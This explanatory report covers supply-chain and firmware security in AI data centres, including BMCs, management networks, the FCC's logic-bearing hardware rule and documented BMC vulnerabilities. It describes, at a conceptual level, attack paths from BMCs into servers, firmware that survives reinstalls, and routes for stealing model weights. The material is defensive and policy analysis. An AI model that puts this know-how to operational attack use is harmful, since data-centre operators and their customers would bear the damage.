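# Trusted Components in AI Data Centres: Firmware, Remote Management and Networking Equipment as Supply-Chain Targets

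## What an AI data centre is built from, and what firmware is

An AI data centre houses the computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. Much of it is ordinary concrete, steel, pipe and cable. It also contains thousands of small computers that start the servers, pass data between them, regulate their electricity and report their temperature, but do no AI work themselves. The software inside these small computers usually comes from the part's manufacturer, and a person who gains control of it can often reach the larger machine that depends on it. A supply-chain compromise is tampering with a product or its updates before they reach the user. Several governments now restrict who may supply such parts, partly out of concern about this tampering.

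### From the building shell to the rack

A large data centre looks like a warehouse with an electrical yard beside it. Modern facilities can draw more than 50 times as much electricity per square foot as a typical office building, according to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The building accounts for a small share of the cost. Export Development Canada (EDC), the federal export-credit agency, gave a typical cost split for a 100-megawatt site in *How Canadian exporters can supply the AI data centre boom* (2026): 5 to 10 per cent for the building, 25 to 30 per cent for infrastructure and 60 to 65 per cent for computing equipment.

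Power from the grid enters through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and then passes through switchgear to distribution units near the computers. Batteries and generators supply power if the grid fails. Liquid carries away much of the heat. In the system Lenovo Press describes, the cooling equipment consists of a coolant distribution unit, a manifold at the back of the rack, quick-disconnect fittings and cold plates, which are metal blocks that sit directly on the chips. Steel beams, pipes and cold plates have no processors, but coolant distribution units, battery systems and many power distribution units do, because they have to measure flow or voltage and act on the readings.

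The computers stand in tall metal frames called racks. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware*, one rack of its DGX GB200 system holds 18 compute trays, nine switch trays, two management switches and several power shelves. Each compute tray is a thin server with two central processors (CPUs), which run the operating system, and four graphics processors (GPUs), the accelerators that do most of a model's arithmetic. The switch trays connect the rack's 72 GPUs so they can work on one model together. A bus bar, a thick metal conductor, carries electricity from the power shelves to the trays. Lenovo's *Rack front view* shows much the same arrangement, plus a drip pan for leaks.

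The drip pan is one of the simplest components, while a power shelf is more complex than it looks. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a shelf with six power supplies that together deliver up to 33 kilowatts. The front of the shelf has a port for a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets staff monitor and control equipment remotely. Servers and switches also have BMCs.

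NVIDIA's (2026) release notes for the DGX GB300, the successor to the rack above, list the software version for each part that has its own software, which gives a fair idea of how many such hidden computers one rack contains. The table groups the main entries.

| Part | Where it sits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Compute tray | Performs the model's calculations |
| System firmware (SBIOS) | Compute and switch trays | Starts the main processor |
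| BMC | Compute and switch trays | Gives staff remote control |
| Root-of-trust chip (EROT) | Compute and switch trays | Checks other parts' software before it runs |
| Programmable logic chips (FPGA, CPLD) | Compute and switch trays | Handle board-level control and signals |
| Network card | Compute tray | Connects the server to other machines |
| Switch chip | Switch tray | Directs traffic between GPUs |
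| Power supply and its controller | Power shelf | Convert electricity and report on it |

The list covers only the rack. Storage drives, many optical modules, cooling units and building sensors are also parts of the same sort. US rules of July 2026 use the legal term "logic-bearing" for hardware that processes digital signals or data, to distinguish it from structural and passive parts.

### The networks, and the one for management

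A server in an AI data centre connects to several networks. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes them for a 2026 design based on the company's Rubin GPUs. The compute network links GPUs in different servers during training, and each server has eight ports on it. A storage network brings in data. An in-band management network carries job-scheduling traffic and gives users access. Copper cables suit the short distances inside a rack. For longer distances, operators plug in optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back so that data can travel by fibre.

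The remaining network is for out-of-band management, which means controlling equipment over a separate channel from its ordinary traffic. An administrator can use it to reach a server's BMC and restart the machine even if the operating system has crashed or the server is switched off. Otherwise somebody would have to go to the rack, which is hardly practical with thousands of servers.

The out-of-band network connects to an unusually wide range of equipment. In the NVIDIA design, it reaches the management ports of the servers, both kinds of switch, the storage appliances, the power shelves and the racks' power distribution units. Each server appears on it twice, once through its own BMC and once through the BMC on its BlueField-4 card, a network card powerful enough to count as a computer in its own right. NVIDIA describes the network as physically and logically isolated from production traffic,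 and says ordinary users never need access to it. Some of that isolation depends on configuration, though. The racks have dedicated management switches, but further up the design the management traffic travels on a virtual network, which stays separate only as long as the switches enforce the separation.

An intruder on this network would therefore have a route to many machines. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, calls the management layer a "blast radius multiplier" because a compromise there can spread across a whole cluster.

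### Firmware and the order in which a server starts

All these parts run firmware, software that is stored in a device, starts it and controls its hardware, beneath the operating system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) that firmware sits in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power goes off. Almost all electronic devices contain firmware, and owners of many devices never update it.

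Firmware in AI equipment, however, changes often. NVIDIA issued three firmware and software releases for its GB300 rack between October 2025 and March 2026. The third required operators to upgrade every compute tray and switch tray in a rack together so that a feature for recovering failed links would work properly. To deliver such frequent updates, manufacturers need a regular route into customers' equipment.

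A server starts in a fixed order, with some variation between makers:

1. The BMC starts as soon as the server has mains power, before anyone switches the server on.
2. In many designs a security chip runs next, while the main processor waits. Slides from a chip maker's webinar on e4ds describe one such chip, the CEC1712. Its boot loader holds the main processor in reset and checks the chip's own code; that code then checks the server's firmware and releases the processor.
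3. The main processor runs the system firmware, which engineers call UEFI, or BIOS in its older form. UEFI prepares the memory and other hardware.
4. UEFI hands over to a small program called the loader, which brings in the kernel, the core of the operating system.
5. The operating system loads its drivers and, last of all, the AI software.

The security chip here is the root of trust, the component that everyone assumes behaves correctly and from which all other checks start. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes the same sequence in general terms, in which each piece of code must pass a digital signature check before it runs. GPUs, network cards and drives start from their own firmware. According to the online guide *Platform Firmware Resiliency*, some of this firmware is stored in the device's own memory and some is stored on the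 same memory chip as the system firmware.

The order matters because early code can change whatever loads after it. A virus scanner runs above these early layers and gets most of its information about the machine from them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, ranks threats to firmware integrity among the most significant that these sites face. It points out that firmware runs with high privileges, persists when staff reinstall the operating system, and can survive a change of disk. Wiping the machine and starting again, the standard remedy for an infected computer, therefore does not reliably remove hostile firmware.

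### Provenance

If a buyer cannot easily see what a component is doing, its history becomes useful evidence. Provenance is the record of who designed, made, programmed and handled a part before installation. (Guo and Tomlinson also use the word for the origins of training data, which is a separate matter.) This record covers much more than the country printed on the box, because one company may design a chip, a second fabricate it, a third solder it to a board and a fourth load the firmware, possibly in four countries.

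*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey for neurotechnology makers, lists stages that apply to electronics generally: design, fabrication, assembly, firmware loading, packaging, shipping and storage. Tampering is possible at any of them. Equipment for AI data centres tends to go through additional stages. According to ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles*, specialist firms known as rack integrators assemble, configure and test whole racks before delivery, so another company handles the servers, storage and network equipment before they reach the site. EDC tells Canadian exporters to expect to sell through engineering firms, equipment makers, integrators or construction contractors, and seldom directly to the operator, so an operator may never have dealt with the firm that made a given pump controller.

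Even in a standard product, two racks with the same name can contain parts from different manufacturers. The GB300 release notes list separate firmware versions for power shelves made by Delta and LiteON, and refer to memory from both Hynix and Micron.

Buyers can recover some of this history from the machines themselves. A NIST practice guide demonstrates a method in which manufacturers store information about a computer's internal components inside the computer, and the purchaser uses software tools to validate it on arrival. A mismatch suggests that somebody swapped a part before delivery, but passing the check does not prove the computer is safe, since a genuine part can still contain bad firmware.

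### Flaws, altered products and malicious updates

Firmware can be bad because of an accidental flaw, tampering before delivery, or a later hostile update. News coverage often calls all three "backdoors", although they need different defences.

An accidental flaw is a mistake in an honest product. In the GB300, for example, NVIDIA found that systems could hang after running for about 67 days because the firmware that manages links between GPUs mishandled an overflow, which occurs when a number grows too large for the space set aside for it. The company fixed the fault in its March 2026 release. An earlier release had fixed an authentication fault that locked administrators out of the BMC. Either fault could disrupt an operator's work as much as some attacks do. Such mistakes also occur regardless of the maker's nationality. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some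 of the world's most important servers* reported that the security firm runZero had found more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from makers including HPE, Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and Huawei. A patch can usually fix an accidental flaw, provided that the maker learns of the problem and the operator installs the patch.

Someone may also deliberately change a device before delivery by adding circuitry to a chip, altering the firmware at the factory or replacing the device with a lookalike in a warehouse. The manufacturer may be responsible, or it may be the victim of an employee, a subcontractor or a thief with access to the shipment. Patches are of limited use against such changes, because a manufacturer that does not know about a change will not write a patch for it, and a software update cannot remove an added circuit. Inspection on arrival and good provenance records are better suited to the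 problem.

A malicious update can compromise equipment that was clean when it arrived, so an inspection on delivery would have found nothing wrong. An attacker might break into the manufacturer's systems and insert code into a genuine release, or a government might compel the manufacturer to do it. Both count as supply-chain compromise. An intruder already inside the data centre might instead send false firmware through the management network, since BMCs can install updates. That is an ordinary break-in, though its effects last unusually long. Prompt patching is the right response to accidental flaws, but it also installs malicious releases sooner.

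In practice these categories overlap. An intruder can use an accidental flaw to plant firmware that nobody at the factory saw. A dishonest engineer can disguise a deliberate weakness as a common programming error, and investigators may not be able to tell from the code alone whether it was intentional. They then have to rely on other evidence, such as who had access and who later exploited the weakness.

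### What an intruder could want

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what it can do. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and a thief with the weights can reproduce the model's abilities without repeating the research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories against the most capable states, adds research software and the data that go into and come out of models. It also notes that a state may be satisfied with stopping a rival from acquiring advanced AI. Customers' data pass through the same machines, often on hardware that several customers share. An attacker can also disrupt a site without stealing anything. Guo and Tomlinson note that an attack on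 power or cooling can take a site out of service, and that the failure of one server can set off a cascade that halts a training run lasting weeks. False results would be harder to notice. In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) reports a warning from the security company Eclypsium that a subtle change to a running system could bias a model towards producing insecure code. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject, and its warning describes a possibility, not an incident. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip gets a calculation wrong, and say that manufacturers' tests miss many such chips. An operator who found a wrong result would therefore have good reason to suspect a faulty chip before an intruder.

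## Why parts that run code are vetted differently from building materials

A builder who buys a steel beam can have a laboratory pull a sample of the same steel until it breaks. If the result is good, the builder installs the beam and has little reason to check a year later whether it has changed. A single round of testing is less conclusive for a server's baseboard management controller (BMC). Its maker will probably replace the firmware more than once within a year, and the controller may be delivered with functions that no test activated.

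The argument for stricter vetting has five premises: a part that runs code has privileges over other equipment, an outsider can reach it remotely, it can change after the buyer accepts it, it can hide functions from inspection, and a data centre contains thousands of identical copies of it. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise nearly all electronic equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States, relied on versions of the first four in July 2026. Its order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (FCC 26-50, 2026) gave such parts a legal definition. One premise can be false without the others being false, and several are true of only some chips.

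### Testing the premises

The first premise is about privilege. Chris McGuire, who filed comments with the FCC, argued that these parts run their own firmware beneath the operating system, in "the most privileged layer of the system", and the FCC adopted the point. This is plainly right about a BMC, which can restart a server and replace its software. It is much less true of the small processor in a temperature sensor, which can send a false reading but do little else. The FCC's wording allows for this difference, since it makes the possible harm depend on the part's "function, privileges, and integration into the device". A steel beam could destroy the equipment around it by collapsing, but it cannot copy a model's weights or interfere with one server while the others keep running normally.

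How easily an intruder can reach components remotely varies even more. Many chips have no network connection of their own, but an intruder may get to them through a connected component, such as a BMC that installs firmware on other parts of the server. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Manufacturer Says FCC Lacks Authority to Expand Import Bans*, Dahua, a Chinese camera maker subject to FCC restrictions, argues that its cameras often run on local networks with no outside access and are therefore less able to harm national security than equipment inside a carrier's network. The objection is fair for spying, since stolen data need a way out. It is weaker for sabotage, because a date or a particular input can trigger a hidden function without any outside signal, and staff also carry updates into isolated networks.

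Parts that run firmware, unlike beams, can be given new instructions after the buyer accepts them, so an acceptance test covers only the version tested. The FCC gave this as a main reason for singling out parts with logic, because they can accept firmware updates, respond to remote signals and activate dormant code later. This is not true of every chip, since some have their code fixed permanently at the factory. Firmware updates also deliver security fixes, and in 2026 FCC staff had to waive an earlier rule so that foreign-made drones and routers already authorised for sale could keep receiving them. Without the waivers, which now run until 2029, installing a patch would have made a lawful device prohibited.

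Hidden functions are hard to find largely because a chip can receive too many possible inputs to test them all. Suppose a chip behaves normally until it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are 2^64 possibilities, about 18 billion billion, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all. Testers have better methods than trying every input, such as comparing the chip with a trusted reference, so finding a hidden function is difficult but not impossible.

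The FCC's evidence is stronger on whether hidden functions are possible than on how common they are. The FCC cites accidental flaws in Samsung modem chips and Intel management firmware, academic work on malicious circuits, and LoJax, malicious firmware that the security company ESET found in real use in 2018. These show that the lower layers of a computer are open to attack, but none is a case of a manufacturer on the FCC's list hiding a function in its own chips.

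The last premise, about identical copies, gets little attention in the order but matters a lot in a data centre. The NVIDIA rack described earlier has 27 BMCs in its trays alone, so a hundred racks contain 2,700. If they all run the same firmware, an intruder who finds a way into one can get into the rest the same way.

Running the same code on many parts also undermines the usual protection against breakdowns, which is to install a spare. If each of two cooling pumps has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given period, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 per cent. But the spare adds no protection against a hostile update that can stop both pumps. A bad batch of steel can also affect many beams, but nobody can choose the moment when they all give way. Uniformity does help with detection, because an operator with 2,700 supposedly identical controllers can compare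 them and spot one that differs.

### Where the FCC drew its line

None of this tells a manufacturer which items on a parts list need special attention. The FCC's definition of a logic-bearing hardware component tries to do so by looking at how a part works. It covers any physical component, from a single integrated circuit to a complete system, that meets either of these conditions:

- It generates and uses timing signals at more than 9,000 cycles a second, and it uses digital techniques. Digital telephone equipment expressly counts.
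- It generates and uses radio-frequency energy to process data, for instance to compute, record, sort, store or retrieve them.

A timing signal is the regular pulse that moves a digital circuit from one step to the next. A server's main processor runs at billions of pulses a second, so 9,000 pulses a second is a very low threshold. The crystal in an ordinary quartz watch vibrates 32,768 times a second, so the circuit of a digital watch would appear to qualify. The figure is the lowest frequency at which the FCC regulates the radio spectrum. The FCC chose it because its legal authority over devices comes partly from their potential to cause interference, and the figure is unrelated to how dangerous a part is.

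The FCC leaves out parts that contain no logic, even if they oscillate above the threshold. Its examples include ultrasonic cleaners and fluorescent lights with electronic ballasts.

| Outside the definition | Inside the definition |
|---|---|
| Nails, paint, glue, chassis, brackets and housings | BMCs and platform controllers |
| Simple resistors, capacitors, cables and connectors | Wireless chipsets and communications modules |
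| A plain battery cell | A battery management system |
| A bare motor | A motor controller or driver board |

The FCC says only that a battery management system and a motor controller would "likely" qualify. It also includes trusted platform modules, which are chips that hold cryptographic keys and help a computer check its own software. A press release from the FCC (2026) uses the single word "smart" for the whole category.

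Most of the new definition's wording comes from the FCC's older definition of a "digital device", which manufacturers already knew. The one substantial change is that the new definition also includes equipment that emits radio waves on purpose, such as a Wi-Fi chip.

The definition leaves some borderline cases unclear. The FCC describes parts outside it as fixed, non-programmable and free of digital techniques. A simple digital timer whose behaviour is wired in at the factory is fixed and non-programmable but uses digital techniques, so the text of the rule seems to cover it. The FCC has assigned such questions to its Office of Engineering and Technology.

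The definition depends on whether a part has logic, not on whether it has privileges, a network connection or updatable firmware. Most of the five premises presuppose logic, so the test is a proxy, and it is broad enough to catch many harmless parts. The order's effect is narrower than this wording. It denies authorisation to a new device only if the device contains such parts from a company on the Covered List, the FCC's list of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable national security risk, and only if that company's own version of the device would be barred.

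### Five parts compared

The order concerns components inside electronic devices, so it does not apply to a building's beams. The distinction it draws is still useful for sorting what goes into a data centre. The table shows how the premises apply to five items.

| Part | Privilege over other equipment | Remote reach | Change after acceptance | Hidden functions | Effect of many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
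| Steel beam | Physical support only | None | Wear and corrosion | Defects, no functions | A bad batch fails piece by piece |
| Bare motor | Turns a pump or fan | Only through its controller | Wear | Defects, no functions | Much the same as the beam |
| Motor controller | Sets the motor's speed | If it has a network link | If its firmware is updatable | Possible | One fault or command can stop many motors |
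| BMC | Restarts servers and installs firmware | Yes, by design | Yes | Possible | One method can open many servers |
| Network switch | Directs other machines' traffic | Yes, by design | Yes | Possible | One method can disrupt a whole network |

The beam and the motor meet the fifth premise in a way, since a site may contain hundreds of each from the same factory. But having many copies of a part matters far more when they can all act on the same instruction.

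Motor controllers are hard to classify. If an intruder took control of one that drives a coolant pump and takes commands over the building's network, they could overheat a row of servers. Another model might have no network port and code that nobody can alter. The second and third premises don't hold for that model, and the remaining concern is a hidden function added at the factory. The FCC's definition of a component treats both models alike.

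Power inverters turn direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current used by the grid. The FCC's listing now covers only grid-connected inverters that contain, or are designed to accept, a component for remote communication, control or monitoring, according to Arnold & Porter's *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026). A similar test would cover the networked controller but not the isolated one.

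Reachability more closely matches operators' day-to-day fears. It has a weakness as a legal test because a technician can add a network adapter later, a problem the phrase "designed to accept" seems intended to address. Based on the table, a buyer with limited time could vet BMCs and switches first, then controllers with a network link, then controllers without one.

### Too vague, too broad and too narrow

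Industry groups objected to the phrase "logic-bearing hardware" before the FCC defined it. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, said it was "simply not specific enough" for companies to identify the equipment it covered. ITI, a technology trade association, called categories of this kind "overbroad and unworkable", and the navigation company Garmin asked for bright-line rules. The FCC responded with a definition, which answers much of the complaint about vagueness. It does little to address the complaint about breadth, and may strengthen it, because companies can now see how much the phrase covers.

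One objection to the FCC's rule is that it selects parts by the wrong property. CTA's *Comments of Consumer Technology Association* (2026) argued that many logic-bearing parts pose no meaningful risk because they neither handle user information nor interact with radio functions, and asked for a test based on what the part does in the product. TIA's *Comments of Telecommunications Industry Association* (2026) proposed exempting any part that can neither extract sensitive information nor disrupt the product. CTIA wanted a narrower rule covering only parts that can route user traffic or read its contents.

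The FCC answered CTIA with counterexamples, including a compromised encryption chip that routes no data but contains hidden logic that could do harm after lying dormant for years. Compromised logic could also create power spikes that interrupt communications, and attackers have already used routers and modems to erase data and cut connections. The FCC also noted that Congress did not limit the Covered List to threats against user data. The statute includes equipment "otherwise posing an unacceptable risk" to national security.

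Those replies work against CTIA's test but do little to answer TIA's, which already counts disruption as a reason to restrict a part. A better answer to TIA would start from the fourth premise. A test of capability requires knowing what the part can do, and that information usually comes from the manufacturer's description, which is what is in doubt. Still, TIA has a point in the simpler cases. If a chip connects only to an indicator light, an engineer can see from the circuit board how little harm it could do, without relying on the manufacturer's description. A rule based on capability would spare such parts, but it would cause a good deal of argument over the ones in between.

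The dispute is also about cost. CTA warned that removing a restricted component from a certified module could force a manufacturer to redesign an entire product, which might take years. The FCC accepted that there would be costs and said device makers should bear them, because buyers cannot inspect the chips inside finished devices.

The rule took effect on 13 October 2026. The FCC first used it to bar a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter that contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. Tom's Hardware's *FCC issues first bans under new chip-level rule* describes the chip as having its own processor, Wi-Fi, Ethernet and circuits for AI, so it is "logic-bearing" on any reasonable reading. Manufacturers may find it harder to establish who made a part. *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that there is no central list of the companies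 whose components trigger the ban.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, thought a ban limited to parts with logic was too narrow and asked for one covering devices that contain any component from a listed company. FDD's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2025) argued for the broadest possible prohibition rather than trying to pinpoint the risky parts. The FCC declined, saying that parts with logic pose a higher risk, that limiting the ban to them fits better with its legal authority, and that nails and glue raise no special security concern.

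The FCC then reopened the question in the same document by proposing to cover every component from a listed company. It asks whether such a rule would be simpler to follow, and whether the agency has the authority to apply it to screws and nails. As an alternative, it suggests a presumption against any such component, which an applicant could overcome by showing that the finished device poses no unacceptable risk.

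INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association whose members build networks and data centres, answered in September that the FCC's power over radio interference does not give it general authority over the origin of every component. A rule for all parts would spare companies from having to classify them. But including screws would not improve security against hidden or remotely controlled functions, and none of the five premises supports including them.

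### Hardware without its firmware

The FCC left software and firmware components out of the ban for now, citing a lack of support in the comments it received and the difficulty of enforcement. This exclusion is in tension with its reasons for the ban. If the banned parts are dangerous because they accept updates and can activate dormant code, then who writes the code matters at least as much as who makes the chip.

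The component rule would cover a controller with a chip made by a listed company, even if a trusted American firm writes all the firmware and alone can approve updates. It would not cover a second controller with a chip made by an unlisted company, even if a listed company writes the firmware and sends out the updates. Yet that controller gives the listed company much easier access after installation. Other rules may still cover the second controller. The FCC interprets "produced by" to include substantial responsibility for designing or developing a device, so a company that wrote most of the code might count as one of the device's producers, depending on the facts of the case.

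There is a reasonable argument for starting with hardware, since no update can remove a malicious circuit. A chip's manufacturer also stays the same, whereas firmware may have different authors with each release. The FCC's line is therefore more incomplete than incoherent, because it leaves out firmware, which is probably the easiest part to exploit.

Two makers of communications modules have proposed definitions of "produced by" that focus on who controls the code. Eagle Electronics, an American company, wants to exempt foreign-originated designs if a US firm exclusively controls the design and the compiling, signing and delivery of the firmware, blocks every other update route, and provides independent security evaluation. Telit Cinterion's definition of a producer would include any company that signs a device's firmware, runs its update servers or holds its cryptographic keys. Eagle's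 proposal would exempt some products from restriction, while Telit Cinterion's would restrict more of them, but under both the law would consider who has the power to issue updates.

The FCC already refuses to authorise equipment with built-in antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, after the Commerce Department found that software a risk. In its separate work on submarine cables, the FCC lists the absence of certain "Logic-Bearing Hardware or Software" components as one of the conditions under which an application could avoid referral to other federal agencies.

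FDD's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (August 2026) said that the July order had only partly closed the gap and asked for a prohibition covering hardware, firmware and software. The FCC is now seeking comment on such a ban, which it tentatively estimates would cost under $50 million a year.

### Why ordinary materials need other tests

A supplier of passive parts may still sell weak steel under a false certificate, or relabel cheap capacitors as a better brand, and the resulting failure could injure people or close a site. Engineers guard against this mostly with physical tests. They pull steel samples apart, put pipes under pressure and run capacitors hot to see how long they last.

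Testing a sample of bolts works because a weak bolt is weak whether or not anyone is examining it. If 5 per cent of a large batch are defective, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one defective bolt. The same method would find randomly defective controllers, but it would not reliably find a hidden function, because every controller could contain it and still pass.

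Dependence on one country is a separate reason to care where ordinary materials come from. The FCC notes that recent decisions to restrict foreign-made routers and drones rested partly on concern about supply, as well as on the danger of direct compromise, and asks whether the origin of simple components should matter too. An operator can be in trouble if the only source of a transformer or a length of pipe stops exporting, even if the part itself has no defects. Inspecting the part would not reveal that risk, so the buyer has to find out how many other factories could supply it, how long they would take and whether a substitute would fit. Stockpiling is a sensible precaution against a shortage of materials such as steel, but it does not protect against hostile firmware in controllers, because the operator would have to replace the spares too.

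## Baseboard management controllers

All five premises for stricter vetting apply to the baseboard management controller (BMC). Researchers have been publishing flaws in it since at least 2013, so the ways it can fail are well documented.

### A second computer on the board

A BMC has a processor, memory and storage separate from those of the server it manages. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, HD Moore (2026) described the hardware with the AST2500, a BMC chip from the Taiwanese company ASPEED, as an example. The chip has its own working memory, and a flash chip holds its firmware, settings and user accounts. The firmware is often a version of Linux.

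The BMC runs on standby power, so it starts before the main processor and keeps running after the server shuts down. It turns off only when the mains power is cut.

Some servers have a dedicated management port, with its own cable and switch port. In others the BMC shares the main network card, so its traffic goes through the same cable as the server's other traffic. The same chip supports both arrangements, and on several makes a command can change between them. A network diagram may therefore show a separate management network that some servers are not using.

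Several internal connections join the BMC to the rest of the server:

- A command channel lets the operating system read sensors and configure the BMC.
- USB and video connections let the BMC act as a keyboard, screen and disk.
- PCI Express, the fast connection that also serves GPUs, lets some BMCs read and write part of the server's main memory.
- A management bus connects the BMC to power supplies, network cards and GPUs.

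Administrators send commands over the network through the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), a standard whose current version dates from 2004, or through Redfish, a newer web-based interface. The IPMI specification allows a BMC "full access to system memory and I/O space", according to Schneier on Security's *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer* (2013). The table lists the purpose of each main function and how an intruder could misuse it.

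| Function | Use to an administrator | Use to an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Power control | Restart a crashed server | Interrupt work or keep the server off |
| Remote console | See the screen and type commands | Change start-up settings and enter the operating system |
| Virtual disk | Install an operating system from a distance | Start the server from software the intruder chose |
| Firmware update | Fix the BMC or the system firmware | Plant altered firmware or disable the board |
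| Sensors and settings | Track temperature, power and fan speed | Hide a fault or cause one |

### From the BMC to the server

An offensive security team at NVIDIA reverse-engineered a firmware package common in data-centre servers to test how far a BMC's control extends. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, the team found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits. The team first presented the research in 2023.

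After taking control of the BMC, the team used the remote console to change how the server started and reached a command line in the operating system without any user's password. The test server's disk was unencrypted, and Secure Boot, which rejects start-up software without a valid signature, was off. Turning Secure Boot on would have given only some protection, because the team confirmed that the BMC could turn it off by writing to the chip that holds the server's start-up settings.

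The firmware also lacked defences that are standard in modern software, such as loading code at unpredictable memory addresses. NVIDIA said their absence made the attacks significantly easier. It reported the flaws to AMI, the American company that supplied the firmware, and AMI fixed them.

A BMC's access to main memory can be useful in an emergency. Moore's talk described 2019 work in which researchers used an HPE controller to read encryption keys from a server locked by NotPetya, a destructive malware program. The server's operating system could not detect this. An intruder could search for passwords or customers' data in the same way, although that controller could read only 16 megabytes of memory at a time.

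Stealing a large model through the BMC's own network port would be slow. At one gigabit per second, a common speed for such ports, a terabyte of weights would take more than two hours to copy, and the transfer would stand out on a network that mostly carries sensor readings and short commands. A thief would probably do better to take over the operating system through the BMC and then copy the files over the much faster production network.

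Sabotage needs far less data. Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers, disclosed in January 2023 that a BMC flaw might allow voltages outside a processor's specified range and so affect its calculations.

### Why reinstalling the operating system is not enough

An intruder's changes to a BMC, like other hostile firmware, remain after someone reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disk, because the BMC stores its firmware and accounts on its own chip. Security programs on the server may also miss the changes, according to InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026).

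Updating the BMC's own firmware is a better response, but the firmware already on the chip may control the update and report the new version number. The iLOBleed malware, which the security company Amnpardaz found on HPE's iLO 4 controllers in 2021, exploited this by faking upgrades while staying in place. It had probably been present since about 2020 and could wipe the server's disks on command. To be sure of removing such malware, staff may have to rewrite the flash chip with external equipment or replace the board.

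Cloud companies are particularly exposed because they rent the same server to one customer after another. In 2019 researchers at the security company Eclypsium rented a whole server from IBM, altered its BMC and returned it. IBM then made the server available for reuse, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All*. The experiment showed that a tenant's change to the BMC could remain after the server was returned, but it did not confirm the disputed 2018 report of chips implanted in Supermicro servers.

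The researchers could do this because someone who controls the operating system can often control the BMC, as well as the other way round. This doesn't require access to the management network. OpenBMC, a widely used open-source firmware, gives administrator rights to commands from the operating system's highest-privileged account without requiring a BMC password. A 2019 flaw called Pantsdown let software on the server read and write all of the BMC's memory on two generations of ASPEED chips. Moore said affected parts continued to ship for years.

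Cloud management software can also expose BMCs to attack. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a program for setting up physical servers, that let a malicious user with permission to deploy a server send commands to that server's BMC. An AI cloud that rents out whole GPU servers has to protect its BMCs from customers as well as outsiders.

An attacker could also target the BMC through a compromised component. The BMC requests descriptions from network cards, power supplies and GPUs over the management bus, and Moore found that the bus does not authenticate the replies. A counterfeit or second-hand card with hostile firmware could send replies meant to exploit bugs in how the BMC reads them. Moore presented this as a possible attack and did not report a case of its use.

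### One vendor's code under many brands

A working BMC usually depends on at least four companies. A chip company such as ASPEED designs the processor. A firmware vendor such as AMI supplies much of the code. The server maker adapts that code, adds features and puts its own name on the result. The operator sets the passwords and decides when to install updates. The code also includes open-source packages written by people who may have no dealings with any of these companies.

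Brand names often obscure who supplied a controller's firmware. Dell calls its controller iDRAC and HPE calls its own iLO, but HPE also uses AMI's MegaRAC firmware in some product lines. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* lists NVIDIA among the companies whose devices have used AMI's firmware. A buyer who orders from two server makers to avoid depending on one may still get the same firmware from both.

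Companies in this chain also change owners. In September 2026, AMI's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* described the firm as "a Lattice Company", referring to the chip maker Lattice. A buyer's record of who controls a server's firmware can therefore become outdated even if the server hasn't changed.

A flawed open-source package went into BMC firmware from AMI and the Taiwanese supplier ATEN, and then into servers from Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. The security company Binarly traced the flaw in 2024, after it had gone undetected for about five years. Some of the Intel and Lenovo hardware will never get a fix, according to Slashdot's *Hackable Intel and Lenovo Hardware That Went Undetected For 5 Years*.

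In 2023, Eclypsium announced several flaws in MegaRAC that it had found by studying AMI data leaked in a ransomware attack. Anyone else with a copy of the data could have found the same flaws without telling AMI.

No rule based on country of origin would have prevented the MegaRAC flaws, which were accidental mistakes in an American company's product.

### The AMI flaw that attackers used

The clearest example of the risk in shared code is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC that let attackers bypass the Redfish login. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it had the maximum severity score of 10.0. An attacker could take control of the server, install ransomware, alter firmware or permanently disable parts of the board. Eclypsium, which discovered the flaw, also warned of "indefinite reboot loops that a victim cannot stop", according to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being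 exploitated, CISA warns*.

AMI released its fix on 11 March 2025, a week before Eclypsium made the flaw public. Most operators could not install it immediately, because each server maker first had to build the fix into its own firmware. Weeks later, Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* reported that the makers' patches were still coming out slowly.

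On 25 June, 106 days after AMI's fix, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the fix or stop using the affected products, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2024-54085*.

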